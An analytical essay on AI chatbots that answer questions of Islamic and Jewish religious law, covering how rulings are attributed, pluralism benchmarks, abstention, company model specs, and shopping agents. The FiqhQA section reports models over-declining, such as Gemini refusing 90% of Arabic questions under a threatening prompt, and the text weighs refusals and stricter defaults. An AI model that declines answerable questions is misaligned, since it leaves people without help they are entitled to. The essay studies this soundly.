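*Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, by the computer scientist Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, classifies Islamic chatbots along five axes:

- *governance*, meaning whether a state, a company or volunteers run the chatbot
- *scope*, from the Quran alone to general guidance
- *authority posture*, meaning whether it presents its answers as education or as something like a fatwa
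- *technical grounding*, such as retrieval or an undisclosed method
- *sectarian encoding*, meaning which branch or movement of Islam it follows

A chatbot that does well on one axis may do poorly on another. The table shows how Ahmad describes six chatbots. *Hadith* are reports of what the Prophet said and did.

| Chatbot | Sources | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari Chat | Retrieves from the Quran and hadith | Questions and answers, with multiple scholarly views |
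| WisQu | Quran, hadith and Shia law | Mainly legal, from multiple sources |
| UAE Fatwa Council chatbot | A fixed official collection | Automated replies to common questions |
| Ask AiDeen | Cites the Quran and hadith | Guidance in the style of a fatwa |
| SheikhGPT | Discloses very little | Rulings from a virtual scholar |
| IslamicGPT | Discloses nothing | General guidance |

Ansari is the only chatbot on Ahmad's longer list that he credits with presenting multiple scholarly views. Its developers have also published its code, so outsiders can see how it chooses passages. Several others cite the Quran and hadith, which lets readers check the wording of a verse but doesn't attribute the ruling. Rival schools accept the same Quran, and their disagreement is often about what a verse requires, so a reader who sees only the verse can't tell whose interpretation the chatbot has adopted.

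If the Emirati chatbot works as described, its users know exactly whose ruling they are getting, but they don't learn that anyone disagrees. That may be appropriate for people who want the official Emirati answer. Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot that answers from Church documents and cites them, also has an easier task than a chatbot for all Muslims or all Jews, because the Catholic Church has a central teaching authority.

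Ahmad recommends that chatbots name the school behind a ruling, present differing authoritative opinions, and make clear when they have no citation.

### The meat question, answered twice

Suppose someone asks whether lab-grown meat is halal. A model could give a bare verdict:

> Yes. Lab-grown meat is halal as long as the cells come from a permitted animal and the other ingredients are halal.

Or it could attribute each view:

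> Muslim authorities disagree about cultivated meat. Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama forbade it in 2021 on the grounds that a part taken from a living animal is carrion. Singapore's Fatwa Committee permitted it in 2024 if the cells come from a permitted animal and every ingredient is halal. Malaysia's national committee permits it if the cells come from a slaughtered animal. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy also permits it with conditions, and appears to accept cells from a living animal. So the answer depends on whose rulings you follow and how the company obtained the cells.

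The bare verdict is close to Singapore's position but doesn't mention Singapore. A follower of Nahdlatul Ulama who relied on it would eat something their own scholars had forbidden, without knowing there was a choice to make. With the attributed answer, that follower would see their own organisation's ruling, and a Malaysian would know to ask the company whether it took the cells from a slaughtered animal.

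If someone pastes the first answer into a family group chat, it looks like a ruling on behalf of Islam. The second supports only claims such as "Singapore's committee permits it", and a cousin can reply that the family has never followed that committee. Even a selective quotation keeps some of this benefit if the name is in the same sentence as the ruling. Names in footnotes are lost when somebody copies the text.

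The attributed answer is more than four times as long, and someone standing in a supermarket may find it unhelpful. It also leaves a new convert, who doesn't follow any of these bodies, with a choice they may not know how to make.

### How much of the range do models present?

Researchers call the wider goal *Overton pluralism*, which means presenting the full range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable at a given time.

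Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this goal into a score. For each question,

Coverage = viewpoints that the answer represents / all distinct viewpoints

and a model's score is its average coverage over all the questions. To find the viewpoints, the researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three of 60 questions about politics, religion, family and other subjects. The participants wrote down their own view and voted on at least ten statements by others, and software grouped people who voted alike. Participants also rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective, from 1 to 5. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group holding it gave an average rating of at least 4.

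The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169, which implies that a typical question had about six viewpoints and that the models usually covered two or three. When a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it, the score rose only to 0.687.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also weighted each viewpoint by how many people held it. With this weighting, the models averaged 0.48, while an answer that represented only the largest group each time would have scored 0.524. It seems odd that answers covering two or three viewpoints would score lower than a one-sided one. The researchers suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes the threshold harder to reach. People might also give a balanced answer a 3 because most of it covers views they reject. If so,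 the attributed answer about meat would score poorly too, since it gives each body only a sentence.

Covering the range of views is also different from appearing neutral. On the seven models and 15 questions that their study shared with a study of political slant, models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41), though with only seven models this could easily be chance. Still, a model can appear neutral by giving a mild middle position and leaving out the other views, much as GPT-4o did when it described scholars who forbid yoga as allowing the exercise.

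Developers can raise coverage considerably. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) measured the coverage of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on situations with at least five perspectives each. It scored 16.6 out of 100 by default and 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. Training that rewarded the model for matching more of the listed perspectives without repeating itself raised the score to 46.7, even without that prompt. A machine generated the perspectives, though people reviewed them, so the score is only weak evidence of how well the model covers what any particular community believes.

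Some ordinary training may already help by putting more variety into each answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that post-training makes a model's answers more alike partly because each one becomes longer and includes information that used to be spread over several answers.

Mundada and colleagues found that models presented fewer viewpoints after the user had stated a belief. Someone who writes "I'm sure lab-grown meat is haram, am I right?" might therefore hear less about the permissive rulings than someone who asks neutrally, although the researchers tested Reddit topics, not religious law.

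None of these scores measures attribution. An answer can cover six viewpoints without saying who holds them, and Abraham ben David would have objected to it almost as strongly as to a single verdict. The evidence also concerns broad populations. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found no study of Overton pluralism in a particular country or subgroup that met their criteria. It is therefore still unknown how much of the range of Muslim or Jewish views the models present.

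### Which views belong on the list?

A model that tries to cover every view may add some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani argue that coverage needs a second measure alongside it:

Validity = real viewpoints in the answer / all viewpoints in the answer

Suppose a community holds five positions on cultivated meat, and a model lists eight, of which four match positions the community holds. The list's coverage is 80%, because it includes four of the five positions, but its validity is 50%, because only four of its eight entries are real. The training reward that Fu and colleagues used doesn't penalise a model for adding a perspective that matches nothing on the reference list, as long as it differs from the others. Attribution is a natural defence, since a model that must name a holder for each view can't honestly include a view that nobody holds.

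Views that people really hold can still get more space than they deserve. The basic coverage score gives a view held by one person in 50 the same weight as a view held by half the population. Weighting by popularity fixes this but causes a problem in religious law, where one learned dissenter may matter more than thousands of casual believers. Models are also unreliable at estimating popularity, so a claim like "most scholars hold" should have its own citation. In a test by Mundada and colleagues, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time, and 71.2% after the user had stated a belief.

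How a model divides up the views also matters. Wu and Bodhwani note that if every view gets equal weight, splitting one view into two can increase its influence, even though nobody has changed their mind. The attributed answer about meat names three bodies that permit it and one that forbids it. A writer could group the three as "several bodies permit it on conditions" and make the dispute look even, or list ten national councils that follow the Fiqh Academy and make Nahdlatul Ulama look eccentric. Models seem prone to the second mistake. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from online debates, found that they overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints. Karo's method of following two authorities out of three had a similar weakness, because the result depended on which three he chose.

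Rulings have to be listed in some order, and that order may also influence readers. Listing the oldest first would favour the prohibition here, while listing the most recent first would favour permission. No experiments seem to have tested how order affects people who ask about religious law. A developer could use a fixed rule, such as listing rulings by date, and tell users the rule.

### Practice that nobody wrote down

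A retrieval system can't cite what isn't in its library. Jacob Pollack and Shalom Shakhna, the founders of rabbinic learning in Poland, thought a judge should decide each case for himself. They opposed legal codes so strongly that they refused to keep copies of their own rulings. However influential they were, a system searching for their rulings today would find few in their own words.

Isserles, Shakhna's student, took the opposite approach and wrote the customs down. People defending Ashkenazic practice could then cite his text against Karo. An undocumented custom, like the separate dish towels in Soloveitchik's kosher kitchens, has no such protection. A community could likewise record its customs for a chatbot to use, though written customs tend to become more rigid, as they did in Punjab.

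A model can also point out where written codes and family practice differ. "None of the codes I searched requires separate towels, but many families keep them" is an accurate answer if the model has some evidence about the families. "Separate towels aren't required" presents the codes searched as if they were the whole tradition.

### Do people open the sources?

Apparently very few people click through to the sources. In the Pew Research Center's study of Google's AI summaries, people clicked on a link inside the summary in only about 1% of their visits to pages that had one. Most of those searches had nothing to do with religion, and a believer worried about sin may be more careful. But Danielle Sobkin's friend accepted a chatbot's ruling about her hallway lights from a screenshot that showed sources but had no working links.

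This preference for the short version is old. In the ninth century, someone told Paltoi, the head of a Babylonian academy, that most people followed abridged codes and asked why anyone should bother with the complexity of the Talmud. Paltoi replied that the abridgments were for people who had already studied the whole Talmud and needed to settle a doubt. In the sixteenth century, the Maharal, a rabbi in Prague, wrote that the codes' authors would not have written them if they had known that people would abandon the Talmud.

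Links that hardly anyone opens may even do harm, because they can make an answer look well researched. A reader who trusts the answer for that reason has deferred to the model as much as one who received a verdict with no sources. Asher ben Jehiel complained that readers of the code only imagine they understand it, and the same could be true of readers who see footnotes but don't open them.

Naming a source in the text avoids part of this problem because it lets readers see whose view it is without clicking. A follower of Nahdlatul Ulama who reads that it forbids cultivated meat has learned what they most need to know, provided the report is accurate. A single reader who knows the ruling can also spot a false report and correct it for the rest of the group. Researchers could test how much this helps by showing believers the same rulings as bare verdicts, with footnotes, or with names in each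 sentence, and then asking what they would do and whose ruling they were following.

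## Declining to rule and referring the question back

Even if a model names who holds each view, the question remains whether it should also give its own verdict. *Sacred or Synthetic?* quotes a proverb among jurists that whoever says "I don't know" has amassed half of knowledge. *Abstention* is when a model declines to answer a question or to give a verdict on it.

### Four ways of not ruling

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "My uncle died abroad. Should we hold the funeral prayer for him here?" The four main Sunni schools disagree about praying for someone whose body is elsewhere. The model could refuse the topic:

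> I can't help with questions about religious rulings.

It could describe the views without choosing between them:

> Among the Sunni schools, the Shafi'i and Hanbali prescribe the funeral prayer for someone who died elsewhere, because the Prophet prayed for the Negus, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died far away. The Hanafi and Maliki schools don't, because they regard that prayer as a privilege only the Prophet had.

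If the person has named a school, it could answer only within that school:

> Since your family is Shafi'i, you can hold the prayer. Shafi'i jurists prescribe it for someone who died elsewhere.

Or it could make a *referral*, which means directing the person to a named kind of person or body competent to decide:

> You could ask the imam of the mosque your family attends, who will know what the congregation usually does. It would help to mention whether anyone prayed over your uncle where he died, because some scholars think that matters.

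The refusal can't mislead the family about the law, but they learn nothing from it. The description gives them reasons to weigh. The Shafi'i answer is a verdict, and they may well stop thinking about the question once they have it, but they chose the authority behind it. If they hadn't named a school, the model would have to ask for one first.

A referral can accompany any of the other replies, and it is more useful when it is specific. "Consult a qualified scholar" gives a recent convert no idea whom to call. Clerics who want chatbots to send people back to scholars would presumably prefer a referral that mentions the imam.

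### How developers make a model hold back

There may be reason to withhold a verdict either because the model is likely to get the answer wrong or because the community has not settled on an answer. The usual techniques are better suited to the first problem.

The simplest way to get a model to decline is an instruction such as "If you are unsure, reply that you don't know." The instruction takes little effort to write and anyone can read it, but models follow such instructions inconsistently.

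A *confidence threshold* relies on a measurement instead. For example, the developer can have the model answer the same question ten times and show the person "I don't know" if fewer than eight answers agree.

Developers can also train a model to abstain. They find questions it tends to get wrong, then reward it for responding "I don't know" to those and for answering the rest. If the reward for declining is too large, the model will start declining easy questions too.

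To measure abstention, researchers count right, wrong and declined answers. They also need to know what the model would have answered if it hadn't declined. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions about settled rules right if it answered them all, and the developer sorts the answers by confidence:

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Medium | 40 | 24 | 16 |
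| Low | 30 | 8 | 22 |

If the model declines the low-confidence questions, people avoid 22 wrong answers and miss 8 right ones, which seems worthwhile. If it also declines the medium-confidence questions, they avoid another 16 wrong answers but miss another 24 right ones.

Whether declining is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer counts as +1, a declined question as 0 and a wrong answer as −*k*, answering beats declining when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). If a mistake is as bad as a right answer is good, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 50%, so the model should answer the medium-confidence questions, which it gets right 60% of the time. If a mistake is three times as bad, the threshold is 75% and the model should decline them.

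OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, ranks the outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. But the ranking doesn't give a value for *k*, which is surely higher for a question about divorce than for one about soup mix.

None of this helps much with an open question. A model might answer ten times out of ten that cultivated meat is permitted, simply because its training text leans that way. That answer would pass any confidence threshold, even though the community is still divided. To make a model withhold a verdict on such questions, a developer has to write a rule that says which kinds of question it covers.

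### FiqhQA: accuracy and abstention in four schools

FiqhQA, from *Sacred or Synthetic?*, is the fullest test of abstention on Islamic law. It uses 120 questions about prayer, fasting, purity, marriage and divorce, alms and pilgrimage, including one about the prayer for an absent person. The questions come from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia that sets out each school's position. Covering each question for four schools in two languages gives 960 items.

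GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers from the encyclopedia's text, translated them into English, took the test and graded all the models, including itself. People checked the drafts and translations and also graded a tenth of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders was 0.77 in English and 0.68 in Arabic. The human graders agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.82 and 0.69. By the paper's standard, 0.68 is just enough for tentative conclusions.

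| Model | Fully correct, English | Fully correct, Arabic | Fully wrong, English | Fully wrong, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 28% | 17% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 26% | 16% | 23% |
| Fanar | 37% | 28% | 26% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% | 6% | 38% | 58% |
| Allam | 24% | 9% | 40% | 46% |
| Aya Expanse | 15% | 7% | 39% | 47% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. Every model gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic, although the questions were originally in Arabic, and Fanar and Allam were built with Arabic in mind. The drop was more serious for Gemma, whose share of completely wrong answers rose by 20 points, than for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers fell by 18 points, but its share of completely wrong answers rose by only two, so most of the drop was a shift to partly correct answers.

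The "partly correct" grade is also awkward here because an answer could get it for including relevant information that the reference answer lacked. A model that volunteered another school's view might therefore lose marks for it.

The next table breaks down the fully correct answers of the three best models by school, with English first and Arabic second.

| School | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Fanar |
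|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | 56% / 30% | 50% / 31% | 35% / 31% |
| Hanbali | 49% / 28% | 42% / 26% | 35% / 29% |
| Shafi'i | 41% / 29% | 36% / 28% | 42% / 28% |
| Maliki | 37% / 26% | 34% / 17% | 35% / 23% |

The FiqhQA paper suggests that GPT-4o may have done best on Hanafi law because more Hanafi material is available online. The paper says Gemini doesn't have this disparity, but its figures show a 16-point gap between Hanafi and Maliki questions in English, only slightly smaller than GPT-4o's 19-point gap.

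For the abstention test, the same three models answered 48 questions in each language. The prompt told them to reply "I don't know" at the slightest suspicion that they might not know the answer, "or you will go to jail." A stricter version added that the user would also go to prison and pay a fine. These are the results for which the paper gives enough numbers:

| Model and prompt | Declined | Right | Wrong |
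|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Arabic, basic | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini, English, basic | 20% | 45% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, English, basic | 0% | 56% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, Arabic, strict | 38% | about 32% | 30% |
| Fanar, English, basic | 25% | about 27% | 48% |
| Fanar, English, strict | 4% | 42% | 54% |

Gemini's English figures add up to 105%, so at least one of them is wrong. With 48 questions, each answer counts for about two percentage points, so small differences mean nothing.

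How often these models declined to answer was only loosely connected to how well they could answer. Gemini declined 90% of the questions in Arabic and 20% in English, though its accuracy differed far less between the two languages. Under the stricter warning, Fanar declined fewer English questions than under the basic one, but it declined 84% of the Arabic ones. GPT-4o declined no English questions under the basic warning and got nearly half of them wrong.

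Gemini's caution in Arabic also prevented useful answers. On the full test, Gemini gave completely wrong answers to 23% of Arabic questions and fully correct ones to 26%. If the 48 questions were typical, the warning prevented about ten wrong answers, but also about eight right ones and nearly all of the roughly 24 that would have been partly right.

All these models are now old, and GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Newer models make fewer errors about Islamic law, but GPT-5 still declined only one of the 718 items in Elmahjub and colleagues' test. Every FiqhQA question named a school, so the benchmark tested whether models admit ignorance, not whether they withhold a verdict when a community is divided. The FiqhQA team adds that declining isn't enough in areas such as financial dealings, where a competent system should notice what the question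 leaves out and ask about it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's rules for contested questions are in its *Model Spec*. Under the version of 27 October 2025, a model asked a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Violations of fundamental human rights are an exception. For example, the model should say that slavery is wrong. OpenAI updated the document on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026, but its notes on those updates list no change to the rules on moral questions.

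Under OpenAI's rules, a model should never avoid a topic only because it is controversial. OpenAI considers such a refusal "itself a form of agenda". Refusing to discuss the uncle's funeral prayer would therefore break the rules, but a model can still describe the schools' views.

One of OpenAI's examples also supports asking which school the family follows. In it, a user wants to know who is on "the roster of the giants", which could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Tokyo. The model should ask which team the user means, unless it already has a note that the user supports one of them. "Is this halal?" is ambiguous in much the same way, though the person asking may not realise it.

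Other examples show how much depends on whether OpenAI recognises a question as contested. In one, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, and the model should reply "Absolutely!", although Jehovah's Witnesses don't celebrate national holidays. In another, a user asks whether it is okay to read hardcore erotica with their wife, and the model should say it is perfectly okay if both are comfortable with it, though many rabbis and muftis would disagree. The examples are meant to stop models from moralising, which is a reasonable aim, but each one also gives a single answer to a question of religious law.

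OpenAI also wants its models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong the evidence for it is. The rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, and a religious ruling that most Muslims reject may be the one everybody in a particular town follows.

These rules are defaults. A user can ask for answers from a Maliki point of view, and a company building an app can instruct the model to argue for one side. OpenAI acknowledges that the app's users may not know about such an instruction, but promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose in ChatGPT itself.

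OpenAI links its restraint to its own reach. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The article also calls the *Model Spec* a target and admits that released models don't fully meet it.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about its rules. They largely agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of the points on which they didn't. But surveying individuals is different from consulting the bodies that decide questions for a community.

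Anthropic's equivalent for its model Claude is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026), which compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people on every side. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive ones. If asked for its view, it may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies to questions on which informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, and it doesn't excuse vagueness about plain facts.

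Beyond balance, the constitution asks Claude to encourage people's own thinking over reliance on Claude and to respect their right to reach their own conclusions. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This is close to the worry about homogenization, but the constitution leaves Claude to judge how the principle applies to a particular question, such as one about meat.

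Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific subjects such as medical advice. Legal scholars quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* find it unclear what sources these guidelines draw on or how they rank against one another. If Anthropic wrote a guideline on religious rulings, a fatwa council would want to know both.

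### Is declining already taking a side?

OpenAI concedes part of this objection in its rule, which states that refusing a topic implicitly endorses the status quo. For cultivated meat, the status quo is eating slaughtered animals. A family that gets no answer will probably keep doing that, which is what Nahdlatul Ulama would want.

Describing the views isn't neutral either, because it treats each ruling as worth considering. That will annoy a believer who thinks one of them is plainly wrong. If the reply ends with "the choice is yours", it also contradicts rabbis such as Wiederblank, who expects people to follow their posek. *It's a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics*, a commentary on Claude's constitution, similarly objects that the document's values of privacy, individual wellbeing and self-determination focus on individuals, not on creating good communities. It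 also says the document doesn't instruct Claude to be good by the standards of the culture it is dealing with.

A model can't avoid having some influence, but it takes less of a position by reporting existing rulings than by giving a verdict. The statement "Nahdlatul Ulama forbids it and Singapore's committee permits it" is true whichever body is right, and anyone can check it. The model can also leave out the line about personal choice, or replace it with a question about whose rulings the person follows.

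### People who have nobody else to ask

A refusal leaves the convert, who lives in a town without a mosque, with no guidance. The other three replies do less harm, but withholding a verdict still does some, because someone who must tell the relatives tonight whether there will be a prayer may be unable to judge between four schools.

To help that person, the model can ask which country or mosque the family comes from and explain the position of the school usually followed there. It can also name a fatwa office that takes questions by phone or online, and mention anything the schools agree on, such as privately asking God to forgive the uncle. If none of this is enough, the developer should count the person's loss as a drawback of the rule.

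A related objection is that people who get no verdict will go to a system that gives one. In the example with 100 questions, whether declining is better depends on where they go. If a mistake is three times as bad as a right answer is good, answering the 40 medium-confidence questions scores 24 − 48 = −24. Declining scores 0, but only if nobody then asks elsewhere. If everyone takes the questions to a website that is right half the time, the score is 20 − 60 = −40, which is worse than if the model had answered. If everyone asks a scholar who is right nine times in ten, the score is 36 − 12 = +24.

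Open questions have no agreed answer key, so a developer can't use one to score an abstention rule. To evaluate the rule, the developer has to find out where people go after the AI declines to answer, and a good referral may matter more than a well-chosen threshold for declining. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for SheikhGPT still gets a single verdict, though the community probably keeps more of its variety if people spread out among apps that disagree.

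### Does a disclaimer change anything?

A developer could let the model give a ruling that ends with "please consult a qualified scholar." The chatbot Danielle Sobkin asked about her hallway lights did roughly this, and she still felt she could have taken its reply as final.

In the closest experiments, by Krügel, Meincke and their colleagues, labelling moral advice as AI-written made little difference. A disclaimer on a religious ruling could work better or worse, because a warning differs from a label and neither study involved religious law.

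People would probably learn to ignore a standard warning attached to every answer. OpenAI describes a similar risk with agents, where asking people to confirm trivial steps can train them to approve everything automatically. Its rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever it should affect what the person does, and people can't learn when to be careful from a warning that is identical for soup mix and divorce.

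Companies also have a commercial reason to remove warnings. OpenAI advertised its March 2026 update of GPT-5.3 Instant partly as reducing "unnecessary dead ends, caveats". Many users were probably grateful, since most caveats in most conversations are a nuisance.

So the objection seems right about stock disclaimers. A specific warning has a better chance of working because it gives the reader something to find out, for instance "Authorities disagree about cells from living animals, so ask the company where it got them." Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* similarly proposes that when a person seems to have missed an important ethical consideration, an AI adviser should mention it without pressing the point. It adds that leading models did this less often than its author wanted.

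### When the model has to buy the meat

An *agent* is a model that acts for its user, for example by shopping or booking. An agent buying groceries can't only describe the views on cultivated beef, because it has to either add the beef to the basket or leave it out. Agents that can shop are already available. Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes* record that OpenAI began offering its personal assistants, called dots, to paying subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that dots can make purchases through accounts the user connects.

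Suppose a user writes, "Order halal burgers for eight people on Friday." The best match in the shop is cultivated beef made from the cells of a living cow. Nahdlatul Ulama forbids this kind of beef, while the Fiqh Academy appears to accept it.

The agent could *ask the user*:

> The cheapest burgers are grown from the cells of a living cow. Muslim authorities disagree about whether that is halal. Shall I order them, or ordinary halal beef for $6 more?

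Pausing to ask the user is the closest an agent comes to declining, and it returns the decision before anyone has spent money. OpenAI requires agents to agree with the user on what they may do and when they must pause for approval. One question about beef is no burden, but a weekly shop might raise twenty, about gelatin, cheese and vinegar, and by the tenth the user will be approving them without reading. The user may also be asleep and unable to answer before the last delivery slot closes.

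The agent could *take the stricter option* and buy ordinary halal beef. If an agent is still uncertain, OpenAI wants it to choose something acceptable in every plausible scenario and to avoid steps that are hard to reverse. This choice is hard to fault for a single dinner, because all the bodies in this dispute accept ordinary halal beef and a meal can't be undone.

As a general policy, this is less harmless. If every agent did the same for every Muslim who hadn't specified a preference, very few of those Muslims would end up buying cultivated meat. The agents would in effect be applying Nahdlatul Ulama's ruling to people who follow Singapore's committee. Some questions also have no stricter option. An agent making arrangements after the uncle's death could book a hall for a funeral prayer that two schools don't prescribe, or it could skip the booking and might omit a prayer that the other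 two schools do prescribe.

The agent could also *follow a body the user has named* in a one-time instruction, such as "For food, follow Singapore's Fatwa Committee." OpenAI suggests recording an agent's permissions in a form with fields such as cost limits and allowed tools, and that form could include a religious authority. The agent would check each product's label against the committee's conditions. An authority the user chose would still make the ruling, and the user wouldn't have to answer a question about every purchase.

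This fails if the committee hasn't ruled on the product, if it has changed its ruling since, or if the label omits a detail the ruling depends on. The setting also covers only the person who chose it. If two of Friday's guests follow Nahdlatul Ulama, the host's agent could serve them something they believe is forbidden.

A sensible order would be for the agent to follow the named body when its ruling clearly covers the product and the purchase is only for the user. Otherwise, the agent could buy something that all the relevant authorities accept, if it costs little more, and tell the user what it avoided and why. If no such product exists or the price difference is large, it should ask before paying. Someone at the company still has to decide how much "little more" is and which authorities are relevant, and that decision sets the interim policy on cultivated meat for everyone who never opens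 the settings.

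## Provisional answers and tools run by the community

An interim policy should last only until the community decides, so a model needs a way to get news of the decision. Malaysia's permission for cultivated meat became public only in December 2025. A model that finished training that autumn and couldn't search the web would keep answering, for as long as people used it, that the national fatwa committee hadn't ruled.

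### What a provisional answer contains

A *provisional answer* marks a question as undecided, gives a date, names the body considering the question, and gives way to that body's ruling. If a Malaysian had asked about cultivated meat in August 2025, a model could have replied:

> As of August 2025, Malaysia's national fatwa committee has not published a ruling on cultivated meat. It delayed its fatwa to consult the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which conditionally permitted cultivated meat in May. The committee's ruling will replace this answer, so you may want to check for it before relying on this one.

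Someone who finds this in an old group chat can see that it may be out of date and whose ruling to look for, neither of which they could learn from a stock disclaimer.

Talmudic discussions that the rabbis couldn't resolve often end with *teiku*, "let it stand", which appears about 300 times. Later authorities worked out what to do in the meantime. They generally take the strict side if the doubt concerns a prohibition from the Torah, and the lenient side if rabbis added the prohibition. In a dispute over money, they usually leave the money with whoever holds it. So a developer may be able to borrow an interim policy from the tradition instead of inventing one.

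### What a developer would have to build

The main component is a register of rulings, kept outside the model so that staff can change an entry without retraining the model. Each entry records the question, the body, the people it speaks for, the date, the conditions and the status. The register needs at least four statuses: no ruling, under consideration, ruled, and permanently divided. Without the last one, a family asking about a funeral prayer for an absent uncle might wait for a ruling that no one intends to make.

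When a question comes in, the software finds the matching entries and the model writes its answer from them instead of from what it learned in training. Someone also has to watch each body's announcements, read new rulings in the original language and update the register. The developer then asks the model the same question in several wordings and languages to check that the answer has changed.

Suppose 200 people a day ask about a product, and staff check for new rulings every 30 days. Staff would find a new ruling after 15 days on average, and by then about 3,000 people would have gotten the old answer. If the correction had to wait nine months for a new model, about 54,000 people would get the old answer.

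A "provisional" answer could stay in place for years, because many committees don't publish their agendas and no committee is considering most of the questions people ask. The developer also has to decide whose ruling replaces it, since Malaysia's decision changes nothing for a follower of Nahdlatul Ulama. And if a million people had already been eating cultivated meat because of a provisional yes, a committee might find it harder to forbid.

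No AI company seems to offer such a system for religious questions. Chatbots that search the web may pick up a new ruling, but only if they find the right page, which ChatGPT failed to do for Egypt's ruling on yoga.

Çelik (2025) proposes parts of this design for Turkey's Diyanet in *Yapay Zekâ Teknolojilerinin Fetva Hizmetlerine Potansiyel Katkıları*. Çelik suggests adding a note to published fatwas, where needed, about the historical and legal setting in which scholars issued them. A digital signature would let readers check that a text came unaltered from the Diyanet, and officials would quickly publish corrections when distorted versions spread. Çelik aims to prevent manipulation, but the same tools could tell people that a ruling had changed.

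### Singapore's Fatwa Lab

IftaSG, the AI project of the research programme Fatwa Lab, is a tool for fatwa research. A member of parliament asked whether MUIS intended to develop its own AI platform for religious information. In the government's reply, *Use of Generative AI by Muslims in Singapore* (2026), MCCY said that IftaSG adapts a language model with written instructions and curated datasets, and that religious teachers keep oversight of final rulings. MCCY did not announce a chatbot for the public.

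Fatwa Lab's *Optimising Fatwa Research with AI* describes bots that extract relevant passages from Islamic texts. One of the project's researchers studied comparative Islamic law in Kuwait and has worked as a data analyst.

With this arrangement, a believer receives the committee's fatwa and never sees the model's draft. The tool might instead pre-empt the committee's own deliberation, if members rely on the sources it finds and don't look for others. Singapore's ruling on insects drew on scholars outside the Shafi'i school, so a tool that searched mainly Shafi'i texts could have missed the argument the committee eventually accepted. Researchers could guard against this by sometimes gathering sources by hand and comparing them with the tool's.

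Koutoub Moustapha Sano, who heads the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, said at a Fatwa Lab event in June 2025 that AI can speed up research but can't properly weigh conflicting evidence. The academy reported his remarks in *Secretary General Emphasizes Importance of Harnessing AI in Contemporary Fatwa Issuance*.

### The platform Turkey wants

Safi Arpaguş wants a trusted digital platform for Turkey, but it is still only a proposal. In remarks quoted in Sabah's *Dijital kontrolsüzlük dini bilgiyi kirletiyor* (2026), he called such platforms an urgent need but did not say how one would be designed, who would build it or when.

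The Diyanet already has plenty of material. Çelik reports that its experts and their assistants have written nearly 600,000 answers, but the public website offered only 1,558. Many of the 600,000 are repeats, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but even a single Ottoman collection contains 11,119 fatwas. Çelik warns that people who can't find an official answer will look for one elsewhere.

The experts search this archive by keyword, and a search for "interest" brings up hundreds of fatwas. Çelik proposes that both the public and the staff be able to search by meaning. Software could also listen to calls on the Diyanet's telephone line and suggest earlier answers, but an expert would always make the final decision.

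Çelik also wants software to merge or delete repeated answers. That would save work, but two answers to the same question may differ because the askers differed. Ibn Abbas gave two askers opposite answers about a murderer's repentance, and software that kept only one answer would lose the reason for the other.

### Dar al-Ifta's apps

Egypt's Dar al-Ifta has gone furthest in offering services to the public. In June 2022 it launched FatwaPro, an app for Muslims who don't speak Arabic. Its *E-Fatwa in the AI Age* reports 6,740 fatwas since the launch, 3,470 of them in 2024. Its *FatwaPro* reports 2,475 answers for 2025, 29% fewer than in 2024. Some questions may have gone to chatbots instead, but Dar al-Ifta may also have counted differently in the two years.

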